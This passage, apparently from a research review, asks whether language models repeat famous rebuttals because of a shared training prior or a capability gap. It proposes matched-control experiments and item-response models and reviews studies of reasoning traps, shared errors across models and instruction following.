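Bisht and colleagues cite two studies of AI agents, which test something closer to restatement because the agents receive evidence and have to change their conclusions. Ding and Li (2025) found that models in simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Ríos-García and colleagues (2026) found that agents carried out the steps of an investigation but revised their beliefs only in limited cases.

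Bisht and colleagues blame the training text for the first result, since journals publish few failures and papers rarely describe abandoned ideas. This is plausible, though it would be a different kind of prior, about how research goes rather than about any particular claim. But the second study points at least as much to capability. The underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software around it for 1.5%.

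An agent can also ignore evidence because of its design. AutoDiscovery, a system that searches for surprising hypotheses, scored each one against the language model's original beliefs, even after earlier experiments had made the result predictable. This happened partly because the system had no step that passed earlier findings back to the model. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that beliefs updated with those findings came closer to the experimental results.

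## Telling a shared prior from differences in capability

If several models bring up the distance of the stars after the user has told them to leave it out, the failure could come from a shared prior or a capability gap. A score on the parallax question can't show which, but the two explanations predict different results for other models and other questions.

| | Shared prior | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
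| Wrong answers from models built separately | Mostly the same | Scattered |
| Predicting the wrong answer from common text, before the test | Possible | Usually not possible |
| Improvement in stronger models | Less than on other questions | As much as on other questions |
| Result on a matched control | The failure vanishes | The failure remains |

A matched control keeps the logic of a question but replaces its content with something invented, so no learned consensus applies. For the parallax question, the control could be about an island that either stays in place or drifts in a circle once a year. If it drifts, the lights on other islands should seem to shift over six months. In the scenario, lighthouse keepers record the lights' positions twice, six months apart, and find no shift. The lights could be too far away for a shift to show, but no text contains this objection about this island.

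Each sign alone can mislead. Students who have never read a wrong solution still forget the same factor of two, so a shared wrong answer doesn't prove that it appeared in training text. The answer is stronger evidence of a shared prior if someone predicted it from common text, and stronger still if the failure also disappears in the control.

### Three models and a constant loss

The numbers in this example are invented. Three models answer questions like the parallax one, and a reply succeeds if it gives the inference and leaves out the rebuttal.

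| Model | Matched controls | Familiar versions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| B | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| C | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

Every model scores 30 points lower when the content is familiar, and the simplest explanation is the prior. The best model beats the worst by 40 points in both columns, which is the difference in capability. Model C fails on 40% of the familiar versions but only 10% of the controls, so limited capability accounts for only a quarter of its failures on the familiar versions. An experimenter who tested only those versions would see success rise from 20% for the worst model to 60% for the best, and might attribute all the failures to capability.

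The subtraction assumes that the two versions are otherwise equally hard. Invented content can make a question harder because the model must keep track of unfamiliar names and facts. If that lowers the control scores by 10 points, the prior's actual effect is 40 points. Experimenters could estimate the effect of invented content by taking questions about familiar subjects that have no famous rebuttal and comparing scores on them with scores on invented versions.

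The loss might also shrink as models improve. If the familiar scores were 20%, 50% and 85%, the losses would be 30, 20 and 5 points. The three models could still have equally strong priors, with model C better at setting the rebuttal aside. In that case the failure depends on the prior and capability together, and subtracting scores cannot separate their effects.

Another problem is that developers use different training text and post-training. One company's model may lose less than another's because its training text contained the rebuttal less often. Comparing small and large models from the same developer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

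### Item difficulty and model ability

Whether a loss counts as constant depends on the scale. Psychologists who design exams use item response theory to separate the ability of the person taking a test from the difficulty of each question, or item. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability θ succeeds on an item with difficulty *b* is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − *b*)</sup>),

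which is the same as saying that the log-odds of success are θ − *b*. A model has a 50% chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher, and a 27% chance if it is one unit lower. The cost of a prior can enter as an extra term *c* that applies only to the familiar versions:

log-odds of success = θ − *b* − *c*.

This *c* is similar to the leakage term in the earlier log-odds formula, except that it affects the odds that the model succeeds rather than the odds that the model assigns to a claim.

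On this scale, the three invented models lose different amounts. The prior lowers model A's log-odds by 1.39, B's by 1.25 and C's by 1.79, so the best model loses the most. If *c* were 1.39 for all three, their scores on the familiar versions would be 20%, 37% and 69%, respectively. Neither scale is the correct one, so an experimenter should choose between them before looking at the results.

To use the formula, researchers give many items to many models and find the values of θ and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. A dozen models give only a dozen answers per item, too few to measure its difficulty precisely. Estimating one value of *c* for a whole set of familiar items is more realistic.

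A common extension multiplies θ − *b* by a number *a*, which measures how sharply success on an item rises with ability. When *a* is small, stronger models do only slightly better on the item than weaker ones, as one would expect if they all share a prior. When *a* is negative, stronger models do worse.

### A card game with a secret rule

Researchers can test a model's capability for induction with a game, where there is no consensus rebuttal to restate. In Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s, players try to discover a secret rule by playing cards and learning whether the rule allows them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, adapted it for a single player and tested 15 models on 26 rules, such as "only red cards" or "suits must follow a fixed cycle". Each model played every rule three times, with up to 30 turns each time. Models earned more points for guessing the rule early and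 lost two for each wrong guess.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 17.3, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0 and Kimi K2 with 16.2. GPT OSS 20B and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 11 and 12. A perfect player would score somewhat less than 30, because finding the rule takes a few turns. No well-known text argues for or against any of these rules, so consensus can't explain why some models did better than others.

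The scores also depend on when a model guesses, not only on whether it finds the rule. After finding the right rule, GPT 5.2 Pro waited an average of 4.6 turns to guess. It gained more than six points when Hugging Face rescored the games without penalties and counted each model's working hypothesis as a guess, although the overall ranking changed little. Most of the other models guessed too soon. When models reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time.

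Priors also affected the game. The models found "only face cards" more easily than "only aces, twos and threes", as people do, even though the two rules are equally complicated as computer code. This advantage for familiar ideas supports the worry that an invented control will be harder than its familiar version for reasons unrelated to a rebuttal.

### Wrong answers predicted in advance

In the parallax case, a shared prior would push models towards a known wrong answer. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of error in calculations in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They changed one detail in each of 67 textbook problems about the atmosphere so that the usual method no longer worked. Before testing any model on the altered problems, they recorded the wrong answer that the usual method would give.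 They then tested five models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and ran each of these nine configurations three times, for 27 runs per altered problem.

One trap concerns two balls pushed towards each other on a frictionless surface. The Earth's rotation bends their paths, and the model must find the speed at which they just miss. The usual method treats the bend as slight, which works if the balls are far apart compared with their size. The altered problem puts balls 4 cm wide only 8 cm apart, centre to centre, so their paths must curve sharply and the method fails. It gives a speed of 4.0 millionths of a metre per second, when the correct answer is about 3.0. Seven of the nine configurations gave the predicted wrong answer at least once, in 18 of the 27 runs altogether.

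This is good evidence of a shared habit because the researchers predicted the answer and several models gave it. But it is the clearest of the 67 cases. In another trap, the researchers changed an "east wind", which blows from the east, to an "eastward wind", which blows towards it. Eight of the 27 runs gave the answer for the original direction. In each of the five traps the paper describes in detail, between 6 and 18 runs gave the predicted answer.

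The original problems serve as controls, which reverses the design of the parallax test. The controls and the traps both look familiar, but the familiar method is right only for the controls.

| Configuration | Original problems | Traps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 98.0% | 96.0% | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning | 97.0% | 96.5% | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash with reasoning | 90.5% | 87.1% | 3.4 |
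| GPT-5.5 | 90.5% | 88.6% | 1.9 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B with reasoning | 88.1% | 82.1% | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 81.6% | 72.6% | 9.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 83.1% | 73.1% | 10.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B with reasoning | 85.1% | 64.7% | 20.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 66.7% | 57.2% | 9.5 |

The strongest configurations lose almost no accuracy on the traps, which suggests that capability largely determines which models fall for them. Ran and colleagues instead emphasise the failure rate on traps whose original problem the model had solved, which falls from 36% in the weakest configuration to 3% in the two strongest. This rate separates the pull of the familiar method from general incompetence less fully than they say. The weakest configuration failed 43% of all the traps, so its 36% rate may be mostly ordinary unreliability.

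The selection of traps also favoured the best models. GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67, and the researchers kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it. The same decline appears within model families that weren't used to build the traps, so the selection can't fully explain it.

### Clustered and scattered errors

The same study contrasts two ordinary textbook problems, which 16 configurations attempted three times each. One problem is to find how much the Earth's rotation affects gravity. The correct answer is 0.69%, and the problem statement includes the approximate value of 0.7%. Even so, 27 of the 48 runs gave exactly half the correct value because the models treated the Earth as a rigid sphere, and only eight runs were right.

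The other problem asks for the supersaturation of water vapour in a cloud, which takes a long chain of steps. Twelve runs got it right, all from the strongest configurations. The answers in the 36 failed runs ranged over more than 40 orders of magnitude, and no wrong value other than zero appeared twice.

The gravity errors look like a shared prior, and the cloud errors look like a capability gap. A majority vote among the models would have chosen the wrong answer about gravity. The 48 runs are not independent, though, because each configuration was run three times and most of the models appeared in two configurations. The link to training text is also a guess, because nobody counted how often that text treats the Earth as a rigid sphere in such calculations.

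Another problem is closer to the parallax case because it includes an explicit instruction to use a set of coefficients named after Turner when calculating how far the smell from a factory would carry. When the models worked in prose, 23 of their replies used Briggs's coefficients instead, and 21 of those called them Turner's. Ran and colleagues leave this problem out of their main evidence because both sets are published approximations to the same charts.

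### When separate models agree and are wrong

Researchers can also look for shared errors without planting a trap. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gave the same questions to four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. None saw the others' work. All four gave the same wrong answer on six of the 198 graduate-level science questions.

Liu checked those six and found that two were grading mistakes. One of the remaining four is a clear shared error. Every model calculated that a particle in an accelerator makes 2,500 revolutions, but the figure in the answer key is 3,536. In another, the models gave an energy per mole while the key gave it per gram, which shows a shared convention but not a shared false belief.

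Liu's case study reports no such agreement on 530 mathematics questions and concludes that models share fewer misconceptions in mathematics than in science. The paper's results table doesn't fit this. It shows shared errors in mathematics too, on 0.4% of a set of 500 problems (two problems) and 4.0% of 674 olympiad problems (about 27).

Models can fail together on a question because it is hard, even if they have no misconception in common. Liu's formula separates these two possibilities. Let *s* be the probability that a model which gets the question wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. For *M* models,

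P(all give the same wrong answer) = *s*<sup>*M*</sup> × P(all are wrong).

If four models are all wrong on 40% of the questions, and *s*, the probability that a wrong model gives one particular wrong answer, is 0.5, then all four will give that answer on 0.5⁴ × 40% = 2.5% of the questions. For testing a shared prior, *s* matters more than the 40%, which reflects the difficulty of the questions and the capability of the models.

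Liu found *s* to be 0.49 for the science questions and 0.78 for the set of 500 mathematics problems. The higher figure may not mean that attraction is stronger in mathematics. When only one model gets a question wrong, its answer is automatically the most popular wrong answer. This happens more often on easy sets and probably inflates the mathematics figure.

Errors also overlapped less when the models were less closely related. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for three models from the Qwen family and 0.47 for models from different families. The drop from 0.52 to 0.47 is small, so most of the overlap doesn't come from being in the same family. It could come from shared training text or from questions that are hard for all the models. The correlation can't separate these explanations because it is based only on whether each answer was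 right or wrong, which doesn't show whether the wrong answers match.

### Consistent errors in finance

A model isn't just guessing if it gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance exams and company reports. They reworded each question, shuffled its options, translated it or added irrelevant text, and measured how consistent the answers were.

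Of the 2,014 errors, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 78% of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Most of the errors are therefore stable, which a prior could explain, but so could a reasoning mistake that the model repeats every time.

The comparison between the two models is more relevant. Of the 4,264 items that both answered, they were consistently wrong on the same 159. Zhang and colleagues calculate that independent errors would have coincided on about 45, and conclude that chance does not explain the overlap.

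That reason could be difficulty. Suppose one item in ten is hard enough that each model gets it wrong 60% of the time, and each model gets 4.4% of the other items wrong. Each model's error rate is then about 10%, so if their errors were independent across all items, both would be wrong on about 1% of them. But they will both be wrong on 0.1 × 0.6² + 0.9 × 0.044², or about 3.8%. This is nearly four times the expected overlap, a little more than Zhang and colleagues observed, even though the two models share nothing except which questions are hard for them.

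An item response analysis would account for item difficulty by estimating it first. Researchers could then test whether models that miss a hard item give the same wrong answer more often than chance. Free-form questions are better for this test than multiple choice, because two models choosing among a few wrong options will often pick the same one.

### Essays that make the same argument

Opinion essays have no correct answer, so when models make the same argument, it is hard to attribute this to a lack of ability. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine essays on 195 debates from the *New York Times*. The models came from five developers and received only the debate question. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the humans' supporting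 arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep the basic hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument. The others wrote about topics such as advertising, religious ritual and the different standards of other cultures.

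The models can produce other arguments when asked. With a prompt that demanded variety, a typical model found 50–55% of the distinct human arguments, and the five models together found 73.9%. Combined, they found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made. This is consistent with models being more likely to produce common arguments, though Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often any argument appears in training text.

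Two features of the comparison exaggerate the contrast. The newspaper invited its contributors, and an editor planning a debate has good reason to choose people who disagree. The researchers also reduced each model's essays to one representative argument, which removed much of the variety among them. Post-training could have caused the convergence too, since the popular argument about cleanliness is a cautious compromise, and people who rate answers may well prefer those.

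Separately built models choose the same argument when many are available, which is the important result for the parallax question. In these essays, though, nobody told the models to avoid the common argument.

### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

When asked whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away, some models recommend walking because the distance is short, and overlook that the car has to be there. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests on this pattern for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* Each contains numbers that suggest a calculation and a condition that makes the plan impossible. In one, the plan is to buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.

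Twelve models recognised the trap in a request and declined to go along with it in 8.8% (MiniMax-M2.7) to 54.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) of cases. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers revised the requests until a strong model failed on them. The differences between models and between requests are more informative. Models with better general reasoning tended to avoid more traps, and requests with more distracting numbers caused more failures. In item response terms, the better models have higher ability (θ), and the extra numbers raise a request's difficulty (*b*).

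However, a single ability doesn't describe these models well. GLM-5.1 carried out the task without objecting slightly less often than Claude Opus 4.7 (28.6% of cases against 31.1%), but it avoided the trap only about half as often (27.1% against 54.8%). Its main weakness was in acting on what it had noticed. In the cases Wu and colleagues use to separate noticing from avoiding, GLM-5.1 recognised the trap and complied anyway 86% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude.

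When the researchers asked some of the models about the relevant fact outside the original task, the models could often supply it. This is roughly what a matched control should show if a prior is causing the failure. But the study did not test consensus rebuttals. The models seem to fail because the prompt contains numbers and they have a habit of calculating with them. The study therefore shows that a habit can keep a model from using what it knows, but not that repeated text created the habit.

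GLM-5.1's behaviour suggests a further measurement for the parallax user's case. A model may register the instruction to leave out the distance of the stars and still mention it. Experimenters could distinguish this from missing the instruction by asking the model afterwards what the instruction was.

### When more reasoning makes the habit stronger

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that training a model to reason doesn't improve its performance on altered versions of famous problems, though it should if capability were the whole explanation. The paper's dataset, *ReasoningTrap*, contains 164 competition problems and classic puzzles changed so that the usual solution no longer applies. One puzzle resembles Fibonacci's question about how fast rabbits multiply, except that the rabbits are permanently infertile. A reasoning model interpreted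 this as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence. In another case, a model treated the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo.

To rule out misreading, the researchers used another model to check whether the start of the reasoning reflected the altered condition. The reasoning model QwQ-32B passed this check slightly more often than the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Among the attempts that passed on one set of competition problems, however, QwQ-32B solved 49.2% and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 59.1%. On a second set, the figures were 47.6% and 56.0%.

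If stronger models do worse on an item, its *a* in the extended formula would be negative, which a capability gap can't easily produce. But the evidence is thin. The first set has only 34 problems, and each score has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points, so the difference may be chance. Both models are also old, and later results conflict with theirs. Reasoning lowered the failure rate in the environmental-science traps for every model that Ran and colleagues tested with and without it.

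### Instructions against a pattern

A third possibility is that some models give instructions more weight than others do. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told 13 models to answer every question in a particular way, for example with "USA". They then inserted up to 50 earlier exchanges in which the assistant appeared to answer "EU" each time, to test whether the model would follow the instruction or continue the pattern.

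Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions of this fixed kind 99% of the time and Qwen3 235B 1% of the time, averaged over five instructions and the pattern lengths. Across 13 models, these rates had no significant correlation with standard benchmarks of scientific knowledge or instruction following. When the instruction called for a full reply, such as a translation into Russian, the correlations were positive but still uncertain, at 0.55 for the instruction-following benchmark (*p* = 0.052) and 0.35 for the scientific one (*p* = 0.24). With so few models, a moderate correlation could easily fail to reach significance.

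Post-training probably explains much of the variation. Llama 3.1 70B followed the fixed instructions 89% of the time, and Hermes-4 70B, which another company built on Llama 3.1 70B, followed them 2% of the time. The two share most of their pretraining, so neither pretraining text nor size is a likely cause. Letting Hermes reason before it answered raised its rate to 68%, which shows that it was able to follow the instructions but rarely did when answering directly.

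Most of this experiment doesn't measure priors, because the pattern came from the conversation rather than from training text. The exception compares instructions to state something true or friendly with instructions to state the opposite, such as "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat". Claude Opus 4.6 followed the true or friendly instructions 87% of the time and the opposite ones 6% of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was one percentage point. Both models certainly know that the Earth is round, so a difference in knowledge can't explain why that knowledge overrode the instruction much more in Opus than in Llama.

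If restatement works in the same way, two models with equally strong priors could behave very differently. An experimenter who found a large loss in one model family and none in another shouldn't conclude that the second has a weaker prior, or that it reasons better.

### A test of restatement

None of these studies told models to leave out a consensus rebuttal and compared the result with a matched control. A suitable experiment would include a familiar version of each item, such as the missing parallax, and an invented version, such as the drifting island. Each version would appear both with and without the instruction to leave out the objection.

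All four prompts should state the objection, for instance in a list of background notes. Otherwise the model would know the objection about the stars from training but have no objection to set aside in the island version. The prompts without the instruction show how often a model raises the objection unasked. If it rarely does, leaving the objection out when instructed doesn't show that it can set the objection aside.

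The two explanations then predict different rates of restatement under the instruction. These figures are invented:

| | Familiar version | Invented version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prior, small model | 60% | 20% |
| Shared prior, large model | 50% | 5% |
| Capability gap, small model | 60% | 60% |
| Capability gap, large model | 10% | 10% |

The models should come from at least three developers, with several sizes from each, to show the effect of size within a family. If the extra difficulty *c* of the familiar version is large in every family and changes little with size, a shared prior is the better explanation. If *c* is close to zero and ability accounts for the failures, the better explanation is a difference in capability. If *c* differs greatly between developers whose models are equally able, the likely causes are differences in post-training and training text.

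Scorers would have to record whether each reply mentions the objection and whether it names the claim that the observations favour. The second check would catch some leakage that the first misses. The experimenters should also measure each prior beforehand to predict which rebuttals will be hardest to leave out.

Finding enough items is a practical difficulty. The quantity of interest is a difference between two differences, and with *n* items its standard error can be as high as 1/√*n* if the replies are independent. That is 10 percentage points with 100 items and 5 with 400. There may not be 400 old arguments with a rebuttal as famous as the one about parallax. Using several wordings of each argument would help average out the effects of phrasing, but they wouldn't count as separate items.

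A capable model might also recognise the drifting island as a version of parallax and repeat the familiar rebuttal. Restatement on the controls would then rise with capability and make the prior look weaker than it is. The experimenters could ask each model, in a separate conversation, whether the invented problem resembles a known one, and analyse the recognised items separately.
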